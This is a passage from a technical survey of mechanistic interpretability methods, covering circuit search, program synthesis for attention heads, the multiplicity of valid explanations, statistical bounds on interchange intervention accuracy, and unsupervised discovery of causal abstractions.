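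They tested this on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate expressions such as "not (not *X* and *Y*)". The candidate variables came from two hand-written procedures, one that evaluates the part in brackets first and one that moves the outer "not" inside to get "*X* or not *Y*". When every swap had to succeed, single causal models covered at most 50% of the 64 possible inputs, while one pair of models covered 75% and another covered 88%. When the minimum IIA was 80%, single models covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference.

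Even a location with no influence on the output would cover 50% of the inputs, because *X* is true in half of them and swapping *X* among those should change nothing. A second model, whose variable is *X* after its optional "not", could cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, for a total of 75%. The 88% is harder to explain this way. However, the search assigns inputs according to which swaps succeeded, so it doesn't provide a rule for assigning new inputs. The classifier in the bucketing method adds such a rule.

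Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined their three mechanisms more smoothly, by adding up their contributions to the score of each item in the list. For the item in clause *i*, the score is

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

where *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve around the selected position, and its width σ depends on that position. The other two terms raise the score of a single clause each. They learned the weights and widths from the results of swaps.

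On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the combined model's predictions scored about 0.95 against Gemma's, compared with 0.44 for a model that assigns all probability to the selected position. The second model is a weak baseline, since assigning equal probability to every clause scored 0.50. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The other mechanisms therefore improve the fit, but much of the gain comes from replacing the single position with a bell curve.

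A good fit is weaker evidence when the proposed mechanisms overlap. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) combined three explanations of how language models choose a pronoun for someone such as a technician: the pronoun the text gave the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the job. The combination's fit scored between 0.915 and 0.995 across ten models. But the stereotype alone scored between 0.870 and 0.991, and in one model, removing the technician's own pronoun from the combination raised the score from 0.953 to 0.975. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that a single mechanism they did not consider might explain the results equally well.

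### When a split means a different procedure

A network can also use the same procedure for different inputs even when the circuits extracted for them differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided the inputs of a copying task by how common their tokens were in the training data, and extracted separate circuits for each group. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only for one group also helped with the others, and swaps between groups worked, which is evidence against a separate procedure for rare words. In a control experiment, the same tests detected the difference in small networks that did use two procedures.

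*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) groups inputs by which connections matter most for each one, without using a high-level model. It treats the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and tests whether each group's circuit works on the other groups. The bucketing method includes a similar check, because it separates inputs only when swaps between them fail. But each swap tests a proposed variable at a proposed location, so it can fail because either was chosen badly.

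### Who names the variable that separates the groups

In the logic task, the method required less human input than an ordinary swap test does. The starting variable was the answer, which comes with the task, and the search formed the groups without being given *o*₁, *o*₂ or *o*₃. Nobody had to guess in advance that *o*₄ would separate the groups.

However, the name came from Li and colleagues, who had defined the three conditions when they built the task and gave one classifier the conditions' truth values as inputs. A simple linear classifier given only the six tokens could not have expressed a rule such as "*t*₂ differs from *t*₄", which requires comparing two tokens. In an unfamiliar task, somebody would first have to think of the right comparison.

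SAE features can be used to describe the groups without a list prepared for the task. In the logic task, a classifier using them largely agreed with the one using the three conditions. But a classifier can predict membership accurately without explaining it. For the cities, the SAE classifier was 90% accurate, yet its most important features were only weakly related to the languages. Reading the names of the cities in each group made the pattern much clearer.

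The next pass also needs a rule that gives the new variable a value on every input, because DAS trains on the predictions that follow from it. Once people have recognised *o*₄, they can write that rule. One could instead use the classifier's output as the variable. The search could then continue without a name for the variable, but someone would still have to work out what it meant.

The researchers used failed swaps to revise the model only in the logic task, where they already knew the formula. The experiments on lists and cities ended with a description of where the proposed model failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method works within a task and a candidate explanation that someone has already specified, and they compare it to a structured search over programs.

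## Searching a space of circuits and programs

An automated search can begin without a proposed model. People design the candidate space, which is the set of all the answers the search can return, along with a way to generate candidates, a score for comparing them and a rule for when to stop.

### Circuit search

Most searches of this kind look for circuits. The candidates come from a graph of the network, as Bayat Makou and colleagues explain. In a language model, the nodes are usually the feed-forward blocks and the attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. An edge joins two nodes if the output of one is part of the input to the other, and a candidate is any set of edges. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so the number of candidates has nearly 10,000 digits.

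No search can try them all. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, removes edges greedily.

1. Start with the whole graph and two prompts: the original, and an altered version without the information that determines the answer.
2. Pick an edge and replace the value it carries with its value on the altered prompt.
3. If the output hardly changes, leave that edge out from now on. Otherwise keep it.
4. Stop after testing every edge.

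The result depends on the threshold for "hardly changes", which a person sets, and on the order of the tests. In the earlier network with two copies of *x* + *y*, a greedy search can discard whichever copy it tests first and then has to keep the other. The search can also stop too early. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit may fail when it loses any single component but still work when it loses two together. This could happen if replacing one edge's value raised the output by 5 and replacing another's lowered it by 5.

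Testing edges one at a time is slow, so later methods estimate all the effects from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's value by the slope of the output score *L* at the original value:

$$\text{effect of edge } e\approx\big(a_e^{\text{altered}}-a_e^{\text{original}}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_e}$$

This estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the two prompts. Suppose the output is max(0, *a*), and *a* is −1 on the original prompt and 3 on the altered one. The true effect is 3, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the slope over steps between the two prompts. Here the slope is 1 for three quarters of the distance, so the average slope is ¾. Multiplying this by the change in *a*, which is 4, gives the correct effect of 3. A version of EAP-IG had the best average score for finding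 circuits in the MIB benchmark. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

All of these methods return components but not a description of what the components compute. For the network that adds three digits, a circuit search would keep *H*₁ and *H*₂ and drop *H*₃. A researcher would still have to work out that *H*₁ holds *x* + *y*.

### Programs for attention heads

A program search returns a rule that people can read. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) searched for Python programs that describe attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights, which add up to 1, to the tokens it can attend to, and copies more from those with larger weights. The program has to predict these weights from the text alone.

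1. Record the head's weights on a collection of short, simple stories.
2. Give a language model a summary of the strongest weights and ask it for a program that reproduces them.
3. Run the program and score its predictions. Code that doesn't run scores zero.
4. Show the language model the best and worst predictions, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version does better on other stories.

The score is the overlap between the real weights *A* and the predicted weights *Â*, known as intersection over union (IoU):

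$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

For example, if a head gives three tokens the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the program predicts (1, 0, 0), the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. A very simple program can therefore score well, and a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads do attend mainly to the first token.

Hayes and colleagues generated fewer than 4,000 candidate programs with Claude Sonnet 4, for about $150, and kept one for each of the 1,664 heads in four models. They then matched each head with the best program written for any head. The best match was a program written for a different head for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. This raised the mean IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 for GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 for TinyLlama. (Elsewhere the paper gives higher means for the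 best programs, 0.69 and 0.74.) So a large stock of general-purpose programs seems to have helped more than studying each head's weights.

A good match doesn't show that the network would still work if the program's weights replaced the head's. To test this, Hayes and colleagues replaced the weights in one head after another, starting with the highest IoU, and left the rest of each head unchanged. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was as low as 16%. Programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical rule for a head that looks at the first token, raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

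Comparing the programs with deletion of the same heads is a more demanding test, because a network may not need those heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone. The models also kept most of their ability to answer multiple-choice questions with 30–40% of heads replaced, but this is weaker evidence because deletion worked almost as well until about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama were gone.

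The programs also predict only where a head attends, not what it copies from there or how later layers use it. The language model had only recorded weights to work from, whereas some newer systems let a language model run experiments on the network.

### Networks designed for extraction

Earlier work by Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), *Opening the AI black box*, extracted whole programs from much smaller recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. Their method, MIPS, converted the states to integers, treated the network as a table of states and transitions, and searched for a formula that reproduced the table. It produced working Python code for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked for code directly, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

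Transformers are harder to convert to code because they mix many quantities in the same activations. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, changed the architecture to prevent this. Their Discrete Transformer stores each quantity as a separate number. Each attention head can only fetch a number from one position, and each small feed-forward module usually takes just two numbers as input. Early in training, each head and module uses a weighted mixture of the possible inputs, and training gradually narrows this mixture until the inputs are definite.

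Extraction then goes piece by piece. A statistical check asks whether each head fetches from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a window. A search over formulas fits each feed-forward module. Finally, the procedure works backwards from the output and substitutes these rules until only the inputs remain. For a network trained to say whether the last two bits differ, the simplified result was

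$$y_t=x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}$$

which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot do. Accuracy was only 2% on one physics task. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so the results provide little evidence about such tasks.

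Changing the architecture also changed the program. When the task was to find the larger of two numbers, the network normally learned the formula *x*ₜ₋₁ + max(0, *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁). When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward modules, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head instead. Both programs can be right, since they describe different networks. But the task alone doesn't determine which program a network uses, and a method that shapes the network to make it readable can't show how an ordinary transformer would have done the task.

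### Counting every explanation that passes

In a network small enough to search completely, one can check whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this with networks that compute logic gates in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

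They compared two strategies. The first is to find a circuit that gives the right answers on its own, then work out which gate each of its neurons computes. The second is to write down a formula for XOR, then look for neurons that carry the formula's intermediate steps and pass every interchange intervention.

| Strategy | What they searched | Candidates that passed perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Location first | Circuits | 85 |
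| Location first | Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithm first | Algorithms | Both of the two tested |
| Algorithm first | Alignments for those algorithms | 159 |

One neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if the cut-off is 0.5 and "and" if the cut-off is 1.5. Each neuron's label has to follow from the labels of the neurons that feed it, which rules out some choices, but many combinations remain.

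The researchers repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce them further.

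They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### How different the explanations are

These totals overstate the disagreement, as an XOR network in the paper's appendix shows. Four of the 56 formulas tried there passed, with 12 alignments in total. Two of the four are "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is", which are the same statement with some of the 0s and 1s swapped, and they fit the same neurons. The other two add a redundant step to the same computation, again written in two equivalent ways.

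The interpretations also overlap. The appendix lists 24 for one circuit, but they use only six different ways of dividing the activations into 0s and 1s. Each of the six appears four times, with different gates that give the same output for every input the network can receive.

For example, one neuron receives NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both are 0). It could be interpreted as computing "NAND or NOR" or as just passing on NAND. Both interpretations predict the same output on ordinary inputs, because NAND is 1 whenever NOR is. An interchange intervention could distinguish them. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, replacing the NOR neuron's value with its value from the source makes NOR 1 while NAND stays 0, a combination no input produces.

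This helps to explain why far fewer candidates passed when the search started from an algorithm. On average, networks of this size had 107,000 interpretations but only about 10 alignments, shared among 2.7 algorithms. The strategies also searched different candidate spaces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interventions. Ambiguity remains either way. In the appendix network, either of two neurons can carry the same "or" step, and the six ways of dividing the activations assign different gates to the same neurons.

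### Replies to the finding

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each is good enough for predicting or controlling the network. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which two equally simple explanations are mirror images of each other, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them. It recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. Using more varied interventions can shrink this set, while using fewer kinds leaves the set of exact fits the same or larger.

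Another reply is that the circuits may look different but do the same thing, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for their copying task. Across 75 circuits from five Pythia models, even repeated searches on the same kind of input found different edges. But in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared across most kinds of input recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges found in most runs.

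Mahale found much less agreement after varying the method as well as the inputs. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi with the right name. Mahale combined choices of search method, score, threshold and other settings in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. Mahale also used a fixed set of rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about the model. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

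The circuits' errors were also almost uncorrelated, which Mahale takes as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable. But about a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right only about half the time, so they probably disagree because they hardly do the task. Even good circuits can share a mechanism and make unrelated errors. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they still agree on 90.5% of examples.

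The statements were still unstable among circuits of the same size. Two such circuits implied different locations for the behaviour 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random sets of edges. The search does better than chance, but a single circuit from one choice of settings is poor evidence about where a behaviour happens. Mahale's study covers one model and one task.

### The best of many candidates is partly lucky

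Even if only one explanation is correct, a search can choose the wrong one by chance. Suppose 100 proposed alignments all have a true interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70%, and a researcher tests each on 100 random swaps. The best one will score about 81%, but on new swaps its score will fall to around 70%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the chance of finding a false explanation that fits grows with the size and complexity of the search space.

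Circuit searches have a related problem, because their scores come from a limited sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small. An edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size, and for EAP's estimates the variation often exceeded the average. They also repeated the searches on resampled data, using three models and three tasks. On average, only 56% of the edges found in either of two circuits appeared in both. They note that this doesn't prove several explanations are equally valid, because more data or better estimates might reduce the variation.

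Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts standard statistical corrections to tests of this kind. For a single candidate and a number of swaps *n* fixed in advance, the true IIA lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured score, except with probability δ. But researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which gives luck many chances to help. To allow for this, the method spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²*n*²). These amounts add up to δ, however long the test runs. If the researcher picks the best of *K* candidates, dividing δ by *K* keeps the chance that any of the *K* intervals is wrong below δ, so the winner's interval is safe too.

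With δ at 5%, a score of 90% after 2,000 swaps supports these conclusions:

| What the researcher did | Margin | IIA is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Tested one candidate and looked once | 3.0 points | 87.0% |
| Picked the best of 100 and looked once | 4.6 points | 85.4% |
| Tested one candidate and checked after every swap | 7.0 points | 83.0% |
| Picked the best of 100 and checked after every swap | 7.7 points | 82.3% |

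The correction for 100 candidates requires a known list of those candidates. A gradient descent search passes through a vast number of them, so the practical solution is to choose one and test it on swaps the search never used.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps they expect to fail. Suppose 10% of swaps are of a rare kind that fails half the time, and the rest never fail. The true failure rate is 5%. If the researcher draws half the sample as usual and half only from the rare kind, 55% of the sampled swaps will be rare and 27.5% will fail. Asiaee corrects the inflated rate by weighting each result by the usual share of that kind of swap, divided by its share of the sample. A rare swap gets a weight of 0.10/0.55, and the estimated failure rate returns to 5%. In the experiments, targeted sampling was more useful for finding failures than for confirming a high score.

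The simple margins are wide because they assume the results vary as much as possible. Asiaee's tighter version places a series of bets against each possible value *m* of the true score. It starts with 1 unit of money and, after each swap, multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(\text{result}-m)$$

where the size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. If *m* is the true score, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researcher can reject any *m* for which it does. With λ fixed at ½, each success multiplies the money for *m* = 0.9 by 1.05, and 62 successes in a row are enough to reject it. In one test on a compressed image classifier with an estimated IIA of 99%, the betting method confirmed an IIA of at least 90% after 64 swaps. The simple method needed 1,141.

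These guarantees apply only to the kind of swap the researcher chose. The same compressed classifier scored 99% when each of its 256 remaining neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

A certified score also does not single out one explanation. Asiaee tested five circuits, with 3 to 13 attention heads each, on the same name-completion task that Mahale used. For all five, copying the circuit's activations from the original prompt into an altered one restored at least 95% of the original behaviour on average. Asiaee therefore treats estimating a score and identifying the right causal structure as separate problems, and claims to have solved only the first.

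## Deriving high-level variables without a proposed model

Some methods build high-level variables from the states of the low-level system, rather than selecting them from the network's existing components, as a circuit search does, or from formulas that people know how to write, as a program search does. The simplest of these methods is based on treating two states as one if it makes no difference which of them the system is in.

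### Grouping states by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, give this idea an exact definition, as part of a method they call causal feature learning. Two states of the cause, *i*₁ and *i*₂, belong to the same group if

$$P(j\mid \mathrm{man}(i_1))=P(j\mid \mathrm{man}(i_2))\quad\text{for every effect } j$$

where man(*i*) means that an experimenter sets the cause to *i*. The resulting groups are the coarsest description that keeps all the information about effects. Merging two groups loses some of it, and splitting a group adds none.

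For example, a smaller version of the addition network takes three inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*, each 0 or 1, and outputs their sum. All eight combinations of inputs are equally common. Two neurons hold *x* and *y*. An experimenter sets these neurons to each of their four possible states and records how often each output appears.

| State of the two neurons | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
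|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The middle two rows are identical, so the four states form three groups. These correspond to the three values of *S* = *x* + *y*, although nobody proposed a sum. The method returns unordered labels, such as A, B and C, so a person still has to look at each group's members and recognise addition.

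The groups also depend on what the experimenter treats as the cause and the effect. If the cause includes a third neuron that holds *z*, each state determines the output, so there is one group for each of the four possible answers. This grouping is the trivial model that passed every test in Pîslar and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. If the experimenter records only whether the output is zero, (0, 0) forms one group and the other three states form another.

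Observing the network without intervening can give different groups. Suppose *x* and *z* are equal in every input. Then (0, 1) always comes with an output of 1 and (1, 0) with an output of 2, so all four states look different. Setting the neurons by hand breaks the link with *z* and restores the three groups. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, in general, experiments merge the groups found by observation and don't split them. One can therefore observe first, then experiment on one state from each group. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) gives exceptions, in which a hidden common cause exactly cancels a real difference between two states' effects.

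Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of 100 neurons responding to images. A horizontal bar made half the neurons produce a joint pulse 80% of the time, and a vertical bar made them fire in a 30 Hz rhythm 80% of the time. The other half were unaffected by the image but fired in a rhythm of their own half the time. The algorithm estimated how likely each response was after each image, then clustered the images by their effects and the responses by how likely each image made them. From 10,000 images it recovered the four kinds of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither) and the four matching kinds of response. Ordinary clustering of the responses would have split each kind in two because of the irrelevant rhythm. The test favoured the method because the researchers had made 2,500 images of each kind, which they could do only because they already knew what the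 kinds were.

Real activations vary continuously, so almost every state may have slightly different effects and form a group of its own. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (2016) acknowledges that the definitions give no reason to expect useful groups to be common. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) explicitly assumes that there are finitely many groups and that the probabilities change smoothly except at certain boundaries. In practice, someone also has to decide how similar two effects must be to count as the same.

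Looser grouping produces fewer groups, but the effect of setting a variable becomes ambiguous, as it is with total cholesterol. If we merge (0, 1) and (1, 1) into "the second neuron is on", then switching the new variable on can give outputs of 1 and 2 or outputs of 2 and 3, depending on which of the two states we use. Most definitions of causal abstraction exclude such groupings. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) defines a broader relation that allows them, and shows how to translate questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals from the detailed model to the simpler one.

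Even when the grouping is clean, causal feature learning produces only one cause and one effect. A high-level model usually needs several variables and the connections between them.

### Hidden factors between neurons

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) tries to learn several variables and their connections together. It assumes that neurons affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor summarises some neurons, and other neurons depend on that summary.

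Suppose a network has six neurons in two layers, with *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ in the first and *X*₄, *X*₅ and *X*₆ in the second. The second layer depends on two factors, *Z*₁ = *X*₁ + *X*₂ and *Z*₂ = *X*₂ + *X*₃. *X*₄ depends on *Z*₁, *X*₆ depends on *Z*₂, and *X*₅ depends on both.

We can record which neurons affect which in a table *A*, with a row for each neuron in the first layer and a column for each neuron in the second. A 1 means that the row's neuron affects the column's neuron. A second table, *Q*, shows which neurons feed each factor, and a third, *R*, shows which neurons depend on it. The first two rows of *A* and so on then follow from *Q* and *R*:

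$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}\diamond\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{R^{\top}}$$

The product ◇ works like ordinary matrix multiplication, except that any total above zero becomes 1. An entry of *A* is therefore 1 if at least one factor links the two neurons. *X*₂ affects *X*₅ through both factors, but their entry is still 1.

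The Boolean rank of *A* is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it, and the method assumes this rank is low. With 96 neurons and three factors, *A* has 9,216 entries, while *Q* and *R* together have 576.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem applies when a system's factors are already known. If the neurons affect one another only through the factors, then a model containing only the factors is an exact causal abstraction of the neurons for any distribution of inputs. Setting a neuron by hand usually changes the rule for computing a factor without fixing the factor's value. In the example, setting *X*₁ to 5 changes the rule for *Z*₁ from *X*₁ + *X*₂ to 5 + *X*₂.

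To find the factors from data, one first needs *A*. Saulus and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by Romain Lopez and colleagues, who showed that the data determine *A* if at least two neurons feed each factor. The result also depends on standard assumptions from causal discovery, including that there are no unmeasured common causes.

Knowing *A* isn't enough, because different pairs of *Q* and *R* can produce the same table. Saulus and colleagues rule this out with their anchor assumption, which requires each factor to have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that depends only on it. In the example, *X*₁ and *X*₄ are anchors for *Z*₁, and *X*₃ and *X*₆ are anchors for *Z*₂. *X*₂ and *X*₅ can belong to both factors.

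Nobody has to know in advance which neurons are the anchors, because they are visible in *A*:

1. *X*₁ affects other neurons only through *Z*₁, so its row, (1, 1, 0), lists exactly the neurons that depend on *Z*₁.
2. *X*₃'s row, (0, 1, 1), does the same for *Z*₂.
3. *X*₂ feeds both factors, so its row, (1, 1, 1), contains both of the others. Any row that contains a smaller one can't belong to an anchor.
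4. The columns work in the same way. The columns for *X*₄ and *X*₆ list the neurons that feed *Z*₁ and *Z*₂.

By the second theorem, *Q* and *R* are unique under the anchor assumption, except for the order of the factors. Some tables have no factorisation of this kind. For example, if each of three neurons affects a different pair of three later neurons, no set of three factors has the necessary anchors.

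The factors' values are still undetermined. Suppose we replace *Z*₁ with its cube and have *X*₄ and *X*₅ take the cube root before they use it. Every neuron then behaves exactly as before, with or without interventions. The same is true of any reversible relabelling, so we can't tell from the evidence whether a factor is a sum or a scrambled encoding of that sum.

A third theorem narrows this freedom. If every factor is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed into it, plus a constant, only its scale and zero point are undetermined, which are also the only differences between Celsius and Fahrenheit. By a companion theorem, the same is true if the neurons depend linearly on the factors. Neither theorem applies when both steps are non-linear.

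These results describe an ideal solution, but training finds an approximate one, which a further theorem covers. If there is a limit to how steep the learned rules can be, the average gap between intervening then translating and translating then intervening is at most a linear function of the training loss. The slope of that function grows with the steepness of the rules, so a low loss may not guarantee a small gap when the rules are steep.

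### Recovering factors that researchers had planted

During training, the algorithm predicts each neuron from the factors that neuron depends on, skipping any neurons that were intervened on. It adjusts the connections and the rules to make the data more probable. Constraints rule out loops, require anchors and limit the number of connections.

Saulus and colleagues first tried this on artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 known factors. They scored each result by pairing every learned factor with a true one and averaging the correlations. The average score was 0.83 in the 13 settings where at least one of the two steps was linear, and 0.63 in settings where both were non-linear. A measure that allows for relabelling gave 0.70 to 0.79 in those non-linear settings, which is consistent with the method having found roughly the right factors but with distorted values.

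A correlation of 0.83 is further from success than it sounds, because blended factors also score well. In six of the settings, a random rotation of the true factors, which blends them, still scored between 0.64 and 0.70. The learned factors scored higher in all six, between 0.73 and 0.93, but in the worst case only slightly higher.

Adding interventions made little difference in the one comparison available. With 64 variables and six factors, training on observations alone gave 0.83, and training with interventions as well gave 0.81. These systems were built to satisfy the method's assumptions, and the algorithm was given the true number of factors.

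### Networks that test for divisibility by six

The experiment on real networks used five small networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They took in a number below one million, digit by digit, and classified it as divisible by six or not with almost perfect accuracy. A person would probably check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of three.

Saulus and colleagues recorded the values of the 96 hidden neurons in 200,000 ordinary runs and in another 48,000 runs in which they set one neuron to its value on another input. They tried models with two and three factors and kept the one that fitted best. To identify the factors, they compared them with four expected concepts (divisibility by 2, 3 and 6, and the sum of the digits) and three irrelevant ones (divisibility by 5, 7 and 11).

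On a measure that detects any kind of relationship, the factors averaged 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for the irrelevant ones. The scores for individual concepts are less even:

| Concept | Best match with a factor |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 (the answer) | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (irrelevant) | 0.14 |

The first four rows average only 0.48. The overall score is higher, probably because it pairs each factor with a different concept, which leaves out some of the concepts that fit worst.

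The method succeeded with divisibility by 2. One factor followed it closely in most of the networks, even though the algorithm was given no information about even numbers. The evidence for divisibility by 3 is much weaker than the comparison with irrelevant concepts suggests, because the expected concepts are correlated with one another. Among whole numbers, divisibility by 3 has a correlation of 0.63 with the answer, divisibility by 6. A factor that has a correlation of 0.55 with the answer, and is otherwise unrelated to divisibility by 3, would therefore have a correlation of about 0.35 with divisibility by 3. The measured correlation was 0.32, so it is not evidence that the method found a separate variable for divisibility by 3.

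Saulus and colleagues point out that a poor match may not be the method's fault, because the networks might have learned a shortcut that works only below one million. This ambiguity makes the method hard to check on any network whose algorithm people don't already know.

It is also unclear whether the theorems apply to these networks. Every neuron in one hidden layer connects to every neuron in the next, so every entry of *A* between neighbouring layers is 1. Taken literally, *A* then has only one factor for each pair of neighbouring layers, and that factor must carry everything the first layer passes to the second. A more informative answer requires treating some connections as absent. The input digits affect all the neurons in the first layer but are not among the 96 variables, so they are an unmeasured common cause of the kind that the result about *A* excludes.

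Finally, a correlation between a factor and a concept is the kind of evidence a probe provides. Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to change a discovered factor and test whether the network's answer changes as the learned model predicts.

### Choosing a target or a preferred summary

Other methods make the answer unique by making different assumptions. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) starts with a target quantity to explain. Its method learns a few high-level causes of the target and a rule that combines them.

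The method uses shift interventions, which add a constant to a variable and leave the rest of its rule in place. For example, suppose *X*₁ feeds *X*₂, *X*₂ feeds *X*₃, and *X*₃ feeds the target. Each variable passes on its value with some noise. If an experimenter sets *X*₃ to a constant, no simultaneous change to *X*₁ can reach the target. If the experimenter instead adds 2 to *X*₁ and 3 to *X*₃, the target rises by 5. The method learns a single cause whose value is *X*₃, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ affect the target only through *X*₃. The matching high-level intervention is the sum of the shifts to all three variables.

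Kekić and colleagues simulated four weights joined by springs, with the speed of their centre of mass along a diagonal as the target. The method found the two causes a physicist would have chosen, the centre of mass's horizontal and vertical velocities, and gave each weight an influence in proportion to its mass. In another simulation, a ball rolled between two valleys and stopped in one of them. The learned cause depended mostly on the ball's motion just before it reached the hump between the valleys. The ball's position near the end would have better predicted where it stopped, but pushing it then would have changed little.

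Kekić and colleagues prove that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, there is only one exact solution with a single cause, apart from its scale, provided that the target does not influence its candidate causes and the interventions reach all of them. If no two pathways cancel, the division into the largest possible number of separate causes is also unique. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear summaries. The target is still chosen in advance, and the application to reinforcement learning uses a single cause.

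Without a proposed high-level model, consistency with the low-level model is usually too weak a requirement to single one out. Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, note that a low-level model typically has several high-level models consistent with it, some of them trivial. They choose the one that best captures the variation in the low-level variables, much as principal component analysis does. This gives a definite answer, but how much a variable varies doesn't show how important it is. In the network that adds three digits, for example, the neuron *H*₃ varies exactly as much as *H*₁ but has no effect on the output.

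| Method | Interventions | Main assumptions | What selects one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalupka and colleagues | Setting the whole cause | A chosen cause and effect; finitely many groups | The coarsest grouping that keeps every effect |
| Kekić and colleagues | Shifts | A known target; linear summaries that don't share variables | The best account of the target |
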